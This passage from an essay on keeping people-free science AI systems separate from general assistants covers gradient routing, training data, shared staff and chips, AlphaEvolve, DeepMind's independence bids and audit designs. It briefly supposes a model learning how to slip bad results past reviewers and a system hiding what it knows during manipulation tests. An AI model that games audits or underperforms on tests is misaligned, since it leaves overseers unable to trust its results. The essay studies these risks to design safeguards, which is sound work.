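Another approach lets the model learn the unwanted subject but keeps that knowledge in a part that engineers can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general method for this. Training normally adjusts all of a network's weights a little after each batch of text. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so text on a chosen subject changes only a chosen part of the network.

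This would suit a hybrid developer because one training run could produce both products. The complete network would be the assistant, and the same network without its "people" part would be the science system. Roland and colleagues built a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. By switching modules on and off, they got results close to those of five separately filtered models with about a fifth of the training compute.

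Removable modules also work better than filtering when labels are imperfect. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data by subject, ordinary filtering left much of the unwanted knowledge in the model, because the model still learned it from the unlabelled half. On the removed subjects, the filtered model matched a normal model that had completed 85% of its training, while the model with removable modules matched one that had completed 60%. This is probably because a module that has started to specialise in a subject also absorbs most of what the model learns about that subject from unlabelled text.

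Shilov and colleagues used an improved version of gradient routing to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as much text as it did after a standard unlearning method. But the model needed about 6% more computing to learn everything else equally well.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to models that have already learned the unwanted subject. The method adds removable sections to a model made up of many specialised ones and directs new training on the subject into the added sections. It also trains the original sections to work without the added ones, so that the original sections' knowledge of the subject fades. This might appeal to a company that already owns an assistant, but the method does not change the parts that all the sections share, and in an assistant those parts presumably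 hold a good deal of knowledge about people.

All these methods have the same difficulty when the subject is people. In Roland and colleagues' main experiment, each removable subject made up about 0.25% of the data. They warn that clean separation may be impossible when the unwanted ability overlaps with the wanted ones. To understand an ordinary sentence, a model often has to work out what the writer meant, so the main part of the network would probably learn about people by learning to read. Removing a "people" module might take away gossip and sales techniques but leave the ability to guess what a reader will believe.

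A removed module can also be put back. Roland and colleagues could completely restore a model's knowledge of a subject by switching that subject's module on again. The company would have to keep a copy of the module to sell the assistant, so it could reverse the restriction in moments.

### Do scientific papers teach a model about their authors?

A developer might try to keep out knowledge of people by training only on scientific papers. The developer would have to exclude papers on psychology, economics and much of medicine, since these are about people. Papers on physics and chemistry contain far less about friendship, grief or shopping, so a model trained on them would probably know less about everyday life than an assistant does.

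A model trained on scientific papers could still learn a lot about scientists, because knowing what authors believe, how confident they are and which objections they expect helps it predict a paper's next sentence. Authors may write that the same measurement "proves" a claim or "suggests" it, depending on whom they have to convince, so a model that predicts this choice well has learned something about their readers too.

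This kind of knowledge is especially awkward for a restricted system to have, because scientists would also check its work. Many fields, for example, treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A model trained on their papers could learn that reviewers tend to accept a figure of 4.9% and question one of 5.1%. Knowing this would help a bad result get past an audit without helping the model understand nature.

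How much a model learns in this way is an open question. Researchers could test it by training one model on complete papers and another on only the measurements, equations and structures from those papers, then comparing how well each predicts which papers reviewers accepted. If the first model did much better, papers would be an unsafe source even in subjects that don't involve people. Until someone runs such a test, developers should assume that a system trained on papers is only partly restricted.

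### Training separately on physical data

Of these routes, only separate training on physical data clearly gives restriction by training. AlphaFold is the clearest example, and none of the effects described above gives a good reason to expect such a network to contain models of people.

The developer still has to choose the data with care, because some measurements record what people do. A network that forecasts electricity demand learns when people wake up, cook and go to bed. One that designs transit systems may learn from millions of journeys where people want to go and how long they will wait. Both use only numbers, but they contain models of people because they predict human behaviour. These models are narrow and would be of little use for deceiving an engineer, but a system trained on hundreds of such datasets might combine them into a broader model of people.

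Data about human bodies, such as the DNA that AlphaGenome learns from, is less of a problem. Medical records fall in between, because they contain doctors' decisions and patients' choices as well as blood tests. A developer could keep the blood tests and leave out the notes, but would lose some information about why a treatment stopped.

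## Does sharing staff, chips and software undermine the restriction?

Sharing chips, software and engineers with an assistant doesn't teach a science system about people, but it can undermine the purpose of the restriction, because the science team's results can help the company build a more powerful assistant. For example, AlphaEvolve has already shortened Gemini's training and freed computing capacity across Google.

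### What can reach the network

A neural network gets its knowledge from training, which repeats one small calculation many times:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient shows how changing each weight would affect the network's error on the current batch of data. Knowledge can therefore enter the network through the starting weights, the data, or the rule that measures the error. The chip only does the arithmetic, so if Google trains Gemini on some TPUs in the morning and a protein model on them in the afternoon, the afternoon run uses the protein model's own weights and data. Apart from rounding, the protein model would turn out the same on chips that had never run Gemini.

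Sharing software libraries is just as harmless. Google builds Gemini on JAX, its library for numerical computing, and Jumper and colleagues also used JAX for AlphaFold 2. The library contains instructions for multiplying tables of numbers and calculating gradients, but it doesn't store what Gemini learned with them.

Engineers pass very little of what they know about people to a protein model. The code they write concerns proteins. They also choose which trained versions to keep, but picking one version out of 1,000 conveys at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, which is roughly the information in two random letters of the alphabet. Engineers make many such choices over the years, mostly based on how accurately each version predicts proteins.

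Sharing can undermine the restriction when it changes the data, the starting weights or the error rule. The assistant team's software for collecting data may gather web pages by default, so a science team that reused it to collect chemical measurements could also collect the discussion around them. An engineer might start from a saved copy of the assistant to save time, and the experiments on shared weights suggest that this would bring in the assistant's knowledge of people. Or the team might let the assistant grade the science system's answers, and the system would then learn which answers score well with a model trained on human text. A developer can check for all of these by recording every file that a training run reads, including the starting weights and the scoring code.

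A less obvious case is an assistant that writes the science system's software. In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to write code, had improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also helped a network for managing power grids find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. Both networks still learn from physical data when Gemini writes some of their code. But their developers now have to trust code from a model trained on text about people. They can read that code, which is much easier than reading a network's weights.

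AlphaEvolve can also produce models of people when its users want them. Google made it available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) quote a manager at the chemicals company BASF, which used AlphaEvolve to simulate its supply network. The manager said the company could now "understand and copy the human decisions" behind its daily operations. WPP, an advertising group, used AlphaEvolve to better predict how well campaigns would perform. Neither project adds information to AlphaFold.

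### What AlphaEvolve has done for Google

AlphaEvolve's largest reported saving comes from the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are still free, and those processors then sit idle. For each job, AlphaEvolve's rule compares the machines that could run it. If the job would use a fraction c of a machine's free processing power and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is:

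−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The machine with the highest score gets priority. Suppose a job would use half of machine A's free processing power and half of its free memory. A's score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On machine B, the same job would use 20% of the free processing power and 80% of the free memory, so B's score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. A gets priority because the job would leave B with little memory for its remaining processors.

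Google's engineers tested the rule in a simulator, including on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and then introduced it across the company. Measurements afterwards confirmed the average gain of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would be like adding 7,000 machines to a fleet of a million identical ones. Novikov and colleagues chose the rule over a neural network trained for the same task because the rule performed better and engineers could understand it. Kohli told Sequoia Capital that when a network assigns computing jobs and something breaks, engineers don't know how to debug it.

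AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program tuned to run one operation quickly on a particular chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices for Gemini by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip, so engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing its candidates on real TPUs. The team used half of the matrix shapes to guide the search and held back the other half to test the result.

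The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for roughly 5% of training time (0.01 ÷ 0.19). Even eliminating the kernel's running time would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%. AlphaEvolve's search took days, compared with several months for engineers doing the same work by hand.

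AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, but this would have happened without it, because Google's standard design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage. By May 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its next generation of TPUs. It had also taken AlphaEvolve two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, one of Google's main databases, it reduced the extra writing to storage by 20%. The May 2026 update included no new figure for Gemini's training time.

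### How much sooner does Gemini arrive?

A 1% saving is worth a lot of money but very little time. If a Gemini training run costs $300 million, the faster kernel saves $3 million on each run, enough to repeat AlphaFold 2's final training run almost 90 times. To convert the saving into time, suppose that the computing Google uses for training grows fourfold each year. With runs 1% shorter, the same chips can do 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as much training. Ordinary growth would reach that level in:

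ln(1.01) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 0.007 years, or a little under three days

If computing only doubled each year, the gain would be about five days. Bringing Gemini forward by a month at the faster growth rate would take a dozen separate savings of this size. This calculation leaves out the engineers' time, which could matter more. If AlphaEvolve turned months of work into days on many tasks, Google's researchers could try far more ideas.

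The gains can also compound. Kohli told Sequoia Capital that as Gemini gets better at coding, AlphaEvolve needs fewer attempts to find a good program, and AlphaEvolve in turn helps to train Gemini. But the gains may level off. If each gain led to another half as large, a first saving of 1% would level off at about 2% in total. The total would grow without limit only if each gain led to another at least as large.

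Google's own accounts of how much AI contributes to its AI development are hard to reconcile. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it. The next month, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), DeepMind's chief, Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities.

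Both claims could be right if AI speeds up many tasks while the supply of chips still limits the whole process. Low acceleration also makes a safety report more reassuring, while a chief executive has reason to sound ambitious. Neither claim separates AlphaEvolve's effect from that of Google's other uses of AI in research. On the published figures, AlphaEvolve has made Gemini cheaper to train but has probably not sped up its development by much.

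### Researchers and methods

Alphabet can easily move people between science and Gemini. According to DeepMind's accounts for 2024, other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce. DeepMind lists this dependence as a business risk because its research would suffer if those companies failed to attract and keep talented people. A researcher who leaves protein work for Gemini may therefore keep the same employer, as many of the AlphaFold team perhaps did when they moved.

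These transfers put no information about people into AlphaFold's network, but they give the Gemini team staff who have spent years running large training jobs and learning which experiments to abandon early. A company could run science and the assistant on separate chips and still lose the separation between their staff by reassigning one person. Managers can also hold jobs on both sides. By July 2026 Kohli was both vice president for science at DeepMind and chief scientist of Google Cloud, which sells Gemini and AlphaEvolve to businesses.

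Methods transfer in the same way. From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve, DeepMind kept using an automatic score to guide the search through a huge space of possible solutions. This approach is just as useful for training a general model to write code, where a computer can run the program and check the answer.

Sergey Shirobokov, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, has since worked on a newer approach, described in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026), that uses teams of agents to improve algorithms for simulating fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes on quantum computers. The scientific goals would suit a restricted system, but such a project also develops skill in getting agents to work together and checking their results, which an assistant business badly wants.

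### Does funding from an assistant defeat the purpose?

Some people want restricted systems so that nobody needs to build powerful AI that models people. Paying for those systems with an assistant's revenue looks self-defeating to them, because the company has to build the kind of AI they hoped to avoid and then keep improving it so that customers don't leave for a rival. An assistant that brings in more funding is also likely to be more powerful.

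A hybrid developer can reply that it would build the assistant anyway. Google would presumably have built Gemini even if AlphaFold had never existed, since its rivals were selling assistants. If so, stopping the science would leave the world with the same assistants and fewer restricted systems. I find this argument convincing, but accepting it means giving up the larger hope that restricted systems could be built instead of general assistants.

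The restricted system no longer replaces AI that models people, and it reduces risk only in tasks where scientists use it instead of an assistant.

The reply also holds only if the science work doesn't speed up the assistant. A project speeds up the assistant if it helps general AI development more than it slows it by using staff and chips. AlphaFold and GNoME both used researchers and chips that Google could have used on general AI, and Google has reported no tool from either project that makes Gemini cheaper to train. Leaving aside the people who later changed teams, these projects probably slowed Google's general AI very slightly.

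AlphaEvolve returns far more than it costs. Novikov and colleagues credit 18 people with developing it, and at an assumed $500,000 each, they would cost $9 million a year. The scheduling rule alone might be worth $360 million a quarter on the high estimate given earlier. Even a tenth of that would be $144 million a year, 16 times the staff cost, though this comparison leaves out the computing that AlphaEvolve's searches use. Not all of the saving goes to Gemini, since the recovered capacity also serves Google's other products.

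The reply is strong for AlphaFold and GNoME but weak for AlphaEvolve. Unfortunately, the company's financial interest favors projects like AlphaEvolve, because a project that makes the assistant cheaper is easier to justify to shareholders than one that gives its results away. A developer that kept only the science projects that paid for themselves would tend to keep those that speed up its assistant.

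If Google's engineers would have found the same improvements later, as they might have with the kernel, the speed-up is smaller than the savings suggest. But finding them earlier still leaves less time to prepare for the next model. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* includes among its threats AI progress so rapid that human oversight and governance can't keep up, so by Google's own standards faster training can do harm as well as good. Hubinger has a similar worry, that a science system would advance technology without advancing alignment.

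### What sharing can add to safety

Researchers have used AlphaEvolve to help make Gemini safer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using it to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and can help detect misuse. The researchers started AlphaEvolve with a simple probe, and one large run generated and tested about 2,500 designs. They recommend such searches for safety problems that can be framed as improving one or a few numbers. The search still required human judgement, because the researchers had to investigate why designs did worse on held-back tests than on the scores AlphaEvolve was maximising.

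DeepMind thanks Rohin Shah, among others, for leading applications of AlphaEvolve. Shah has argued against giving up human oversight to avoid human models. Helping safety researchers partly addresses Hubinger's objection, but AlphaEvolve also speeds up the model they are trying to make safe. Nobody has published a comparison of the two effects.

A restricted system can benefit more directly from the assistant's security and evaluation staff. A small company that built only protein models might struggle to protect its weights from a well-funded thief, whereas a hybrid developer already has specialists guarding its assistant, a far more valuable model. Google's safety assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, which used both internal and outside testers, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The staff who assess biological risks could also examine a system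 that designs proteins, since such a system can be dangerous even if it contains no information about people.

The manipulation tests could be even more useful for a broad science system like the one Hubinger proposed. They measure an ability that the restriction is supposed to prevent, so a developer could adapt them to check whether knowledge of people had entered through the data. The system would need some way to communicate with the testers, which AlphaFold lacks. A high score would be much more informative than a low one, since a system that had learned only from physical data should not know how to change anyone's mind. A low score would be only weak evidence of ignorance, because a system might know a good deal about people and fail to use it in the test.

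## Can a developer with both kinds of system commit to keeping them apart?

A hybrid developer can credibly commit to keeping its science systems apart from its assistant only if someone outside the company can enforce the commitment. Google has tried weaker arrangements. DeepMind's leaders asked for independence for years and didn't get it. A DeepMind health unit that had promised to keep patient data away from Google became part of Google.

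### DeepMind's bids for independence

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and reorganised itself the next year under a new holding company, Alphabet. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a standalone company within the group, as Google's self-driving car unit, Waymo, soon did. Senior executives, including Ruth Porat, then the finance chief, opposed the idea. According to people familiar with the effort, the executives argued that AI was too strategic to let go, and that Waymo could expect many kinds of customer while DeepMind had only one, Google.

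The second reason applies to most restricted science systems. A unit that gets all its money from its parent gains little from legal independence, because the parent can still stop paying.

DeepMind's leaders kept trying, and at a retreat in Scotland in 2017 they told staff they planned to break away. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on how the talks ended. DeepMind had proposed several structures, including a partial spinout and a legal form that non-profit groups use. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, and the job of reviewing DeepMind's work went to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

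In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to avoid falling behind in AI (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). After Hassabis stepped down in August 2026, several engineers said they feared the "firewall" between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down (Nolan, 2026, *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis*). Google disputes this, but the firewall was only ever a custom, which Google's management could change at any time.

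An independent DeepMind would probably still have become a hybrid developer, because the lab was pursuing general intelligence from the start. Independence would not have made its systems any more restricted, but it might have protected Hassabis's freedom to spend money on protein research.

### The Streams promise

In 2015 DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a group of public hospitals in London. DeepMind's Streams app alerted doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury. The app used a standard National Health Service formula and contained no AI, but it needed identifiable patient records. In July 2017 Britain's data regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind (2017) admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and people's fears about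 a well-known technology company working in health.

Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, had tried to calm those fears in 2016 by promising that "at no stage" would patient data "ever be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", according to Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018). DeepMind also stated on its website that data "will never be connected to Google accounts or services".

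DeepMind also appointed a panel of outsiders to watch over the health unit. They didn't have to sign confidentiality agreements, and they could hire their own experts at the unit's expense. In June 2018 the panel asked what would happen if Alphabet ordered the unit to break a promise, or if a new chief executive took over (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). The law would still apply, but the unit had made promises that went further than the law, and the panel saw nothing to stop later managers from dropping them. It recommended that the unit entrench its separation from Alphabet. It also asked what "connected" meant, since a breast-screening project was already going to use Google's cloud service.

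Five months later, on 13 November, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018) that the Streams team would join Google. Julia Powles, a legal researcher who had studied DeepMind's hospital deals, called the move "trust demolition", according to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind won’t share patient data with Google ‘at this stage’*. Dominic King, who ran the unit, replied that the data belonged to the hospitals, that "at this stage" no contracts had moved to Google, and that none would move without the hospitals' consent. A spokesperson made the same argument to The Verge Today (2018), where Powles dismissed it as "a sleight of hand". Research Professional News reported that the move also ended the review panel.

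DeepMind (2019) announced on 18 September that the transfer was complete. Five of the six hospital trusts involved had signed their agreements over to Google, according to Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019). The Royal Free was also moving Streams onto Google's cloud. Yeovil District Hospital decided it didn't need the app and let its contract end.

Whether Google broke the promise depends on what "linked" means. The hospitals kept legal control of the records, and there is no sign that Google used them for advertising or to build its own products. But Streams itself had become a Google product, and most patients who read Suleyman's promise in 2016 would have thought it ruled that out.

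The hospitals' contracts held up much better than the public promise, because Google couldn't take over a contract until the hospital agreed. But the contracts didn't require Google to keep developing the app, and in 2021 Google announced that it was closing the app.

A promise that a science system will never be "connected" to Gemini would be just as vague. It might or might not cover Gemini's weights, data Gemini wrote or selected, code Gemini wrote, and a Gemini agent that calls the system as a tool. Each would need its own rule, and someone outside the company would need a right like the hospitals' to refuse a change.

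### A separate company

Alphabet let Isomorphic Labs, one of its science businesses, become a separate company only months after turning down DeepMind's bid for independence. According to NBC Philadelphia's *Inside Isomorphic Labs, the secretive AI life sciences startup*, Hassabis and DeepMind's chief business officer, Colin Murdoch, brought Alphabet a plan to use AlphaFold for drug discovery, and Google first invested in November 2021. Isomorphic could expect drug companies as customers, so Alphabet's second objection to an independent DeepMind didn't apply.

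Isomorphic's budget has some protection because it is a separate company. The money it has raised belongs to it, and the outside investors would object if Alphabet tried to spend that money on Gemini. But Alphabet remains in control. In late 2025, months after outsiders first invested, the company-data service Endole still listed Alphabet as the controller of Isomorphic's British company, which had a single shareholder. The outsiders presumably own shares in a company above it. They are also protecting drug discovery rather than a restriction, so they would probably want Isomorphic to add a language model if that would produce drugs faster.

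The two companies' knowledge is much less separate. Isomorphic had to hire most of its team from scratch, because some of the DeepMind employees who had worked on the plan stayed at DeepMind. But Hassabis ran both companies for almost five years, and they worked together on AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic has also used Google Cloud since it began, which is harmless in itself. Alphabet could give Isomorphic a copy of Gemini without breaking any rule that comes with being a separate company.

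Outsiders learn more about a developer's spending than about how it trained its models. Sifted found in Isomorphic's accounts that research and development spending rose from £12 million in 2022 to £49 million in 2023. But companies don't have to disclose in their accounts what data a network was trained on or where its weights came from.

### Separation by law

American regulators once imposed a much stricter separation on AT&T, the telephone monopoly that owned Bell Labs. By the late 1970s AT&T wanted to sell services that combined telephone lines with computing. In a 1980 ruling known as Computer II, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed this only through a separate subsidiary. The subsidiary had to have its own officers, accounts, computers, and sales and maintenance staff, and it had to pay for any research AT&T did for it. It had to write its own software or buy it from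 an unrelated company, except for standard products on open sale. AT&T couldn't give it confidential information about telephone customers without offering the same information to everyone. The two companies had to record every transfer of money, staff or assets in writing so that the FCC could inspect the records.

Replacing "software" with "weights" and "customer information" with "training data" would turn this into something close to a rule for hybrid developers. The original dealt directly with what passed between the two businesses and gave a regulator the records to check.

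With Computer II, the FCC wanted to stop telephone customers from paying for AT&T's computer business, but a hybrid developer's science work depends on that kind of payment. A regulator who copied the rule would have to let revenue from the general assistant fund the science system while still blocking transfers of weights and data between them.

The rule was also expensive and short-lived. In 1981 the FCC refused to let AT&T store voice messages in its own telephone exchanges, where the equipment would have been cheapest to run. The subsidiary opened in January 1983, but by 1986 the FCC had concluded that duplicating staff and equipment cost the public more than the protection was worth, and it released AT&T from the requirement. The FCC planned to rely on accounting rules instead, although a federal appeals court twice found fault with its reasons for treating the local telephone companies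 the same way.

Britain has kept a barrier of this kind for longer. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament made the largest banks separate, or "ring-fence", their household deposits from their investment banking. Since January 2019 each ring-fenced bank has needed its own board and capital, and has had to deal with the rest of its group on the terms it would give an unrelated company. One parent company can still own both sides. The two sides can share computer systems, but only through a company that would keep running if the investment bank failed.

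A ring fence protects money that is already inside it. The parent can't take capital out of the bank if that would leave it with less than regulators require, but nobody can make the parent keep investing in a healthy one. A developer could protect a science budget in a similar way by paying for several years in advance. Suppose a project needs $50 million at the end of each year for ten years, and a fund can earn 3% a year above inflation. The developer would have to put in:

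$50 million × (1 − 1.03⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $427 million

That is less than 1% of what Alphabet spent on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. If a charity or an independent trust held the fund, Alphabet couldn't take the money back to spend on a Gemini model that was behind schedule. Losing that option would matter more to Alphabet than the money itself, which is why companies prefer to set science budgets year by year.

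No ring-fenced British bank has failed, so nobody knows how well ring-fencing would work in the kind of crisis it was designed for. But the government has already relaxed the rules after a smaller one. In March 2023 HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought the failing British arm of Silicon Valley Bank over a weekend for £1, and the government changed the rules so that the new subsidiary could be exempt from some of them. In 2025 it also raised the threshold at which banks have to comply from £25 billion of household and similar deposits to £35 billion. These changes may have been sensible, but if legislation kept a science system separate, the government would face similar pressure to relax it whenever the country seemed to be losing an AI race.

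Bank supervisors can check a ring fence because they have the legal power to demand documents. They mostly look at capital, contracts and who bears which losses. A regulator of science systems would need similar powers and a very different staff.

### Separate accounts and outside inspectors

Publishing separate accounts is the cheapest and weakest safeguard. DeepMind's annual accounts combine AlphaFold with Gemini, even though an independent auditor signs them. A developer could publish what it spends on restricted science each year in money, staff and chip-hours, with separate figures for systems that are restricted only in how they are used. Outsiders could then see if the developer cut that spending, but they couldn't prevent it.

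Outsiders might discover a breach late. Once the FCC relied on accounting rules, telephone companies had to explain how they divided shared costs between regulated and unregulated businesses, and have outside auditors check the results. In 1990 the FCC took action against the telephone group NYNEX because a NYNEX purchasing company had overcharged the group's local telephone companies during the 1980s. Customers had been paying the inflated costs for years. Accounts also don't record what happens to a model's weights, so if an engineer copies a network, which takes minutes, and no money changes hands, accountants have no reason to notice.

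Inspectors with access to a company's staff and computers could notice if it broke a commitment to keep the two kinds of system apart. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, much the same access as employees, and it compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

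These arrangements are too new to have a track record. They do not protect a science budget, and neither company has announced that its assessors will check whether an assistant and a restricted system are kept apart. But people with this kind of access could do so if a developer included it in their scope. Any right to redact could not then extend to the main finding, because a report that omitted whether the assistant's weights had entered the science system would be useless.

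DeepMind's health panel shows how voluntary inspection can fail. Its members had broad access, money for experts and freedom to publish their concerns, and they identified the right danger months in advance. But they had no power to block the move, and the panel ended along with the unit it was watching. An inspector who reports to a regulator, or whose contract only an outside party can end, would be harder to remove when inspection mattered most.

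### What an audit would have to record

Inspectors can't tell by looking at a finished network what it learned from, so they need a record of how the developer made it. For each training run, the record would have to include:

1. The starting weights. If they were random, the inspector needs the program and the seed number that produced them. If they came from an earlier network, the inspector needs that network's record as well, and so on back to random numbers.
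2. The data. This means every file the run read, where it came from, and any model that wrote, filtered or selected it.
3. The error rule. If another model helped to score the network's answers, its record belongs here too.
4. Intermediate versions. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the order in which the network saw the data between them.
5. The computing. The inspector compares the chip-hours in the records with the total that the machines logged, since a gap could mean a training run that nobody recorded.
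6. The system in use. This covers which weights are running now, and which other models and documents the system can reach.

Each file also needs a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from its contents and that changes if anyone alters the file. To prevent it from rewriting the history later, the developer would give the fingerprints to the inspector at the time. DeepMind Health was working on something similar in 2018. Its Independent Review Panel describes a planned log of how the unit's systems had processed patient data, that nobody could modify afterwards and that outsiders could eventually audit.

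The inspector would trace AlphaFold 2's final networks to random starting weights, the Protein Data Bank, public protein sequences, and the predictions of one earlier network, which also started from random weights and learned from the same data. None of these records would include a language model. AlphaProof's record would lead to Gemini, which translated its practice problems, and to the text used to train the language model it started from. AlphaEvolve's record would lead directly to Gemini.

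A developer could still falsify the record, so the inspector should repeat some of the training. The inspector starts from one saved version, trains on the recorded data, and checks that the result matches the next saved version, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. For a narrow system, the inspector can afford to repeat all of the training. AlphaFold 2's final run would cost about $34,000 to repeat, and all six of its networks about $203,000.

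The same check on a $300 million run would cost another $300 million. The inspector could instead divide the run into 100 stretches and repeat ten at random, for about $30 million. If the developer secretly used other data in 20 of the stretches, the inspector would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If it did so in only one, the chance would be 10%. One stretch might be enough to defeat the restriction, because fine-tuning can teach a model a lot from a little text. Restriction by training is therefore easy to verify in a system like AlphaFold but hard in the broad science system Hubinger imagined, where the restriction would matter more.

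Fingerprints can prove that a developer used a certain file, but somebody still has to open the file and judge whether it contains information about people.

### What separation costs

Every barrier between the science system and the assistant reduces the savings that made it attractive to have both in one company. In the earlier example, a science system added 10 to the costs of a firm that also sold an assistant, but would have cost 20 on its own. If the law forced the firm to separate the two completely, science would cost the full 20, so a system that earned 6 would need a subsidy of 14 instead of 4. A system that earned 12 would need a subsidy of 8 instead of none.

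A narrower barrier is cheaper. Suppose 7 of the 10 saved comes from sharing chips, buildings, security staff and ordinary software, and 3 from sharing weights and data. A rule that banned sharing weights and data but allowed the rest would raise the cost of science from 10 to 13, so the science system, which earns 6, would need a subsidy of 7. The rule would also keep most of the assistant's information about people out of the science system. Requiring separate computers and sales staff, as Computer II did, would add a lot of cost and very little protection.

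How much a developer would give up by keeping the two kinds of system apart depends heavily on the science system. AlphaFold took neither weights nor data from Gemini, so Google could promise never to mix them, and let an inspector check, while giving up almost nothing. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, so the same promise would turn it into a different product. The promise would also be expensive for a broad science system, because the developer couldn't start from its assistant's weights.

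Separating the staff would mainly help protect the science team. A two-year ban on managers transferring scientists to the assistant would have prevented Google from moving John Jumper to its coding group, but he could still have left for Anthropic, as he did within months.

A developer that builds only science systems avoids many of these problems. It has no assistant team competing for its researchers and no chatbot to which managers could move the science budget. It is also easier to inspect. If a company makes only protein models, finding a large language model on its training machines would itself be a reason to ask questions. A hybrid developer has language models and huge collections of human text everywhere, so an inspector has to establish that none of them reached one particular network.

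A company that builds only restricted science AI still needs the same audit of starting weights, because anyone can download an open language model and fine-tune it on chemistry. It also has to pay the full cost of developing its system on its own, and its backers can change their minds. If money runs short, adding an assistant or selling to a firm that has one may be the quickest way to stay open. DeepMind had almost no revenue when it sold to Google in 2014, and its founders expected the deal to give them both money for research and the freedom to pursue it.
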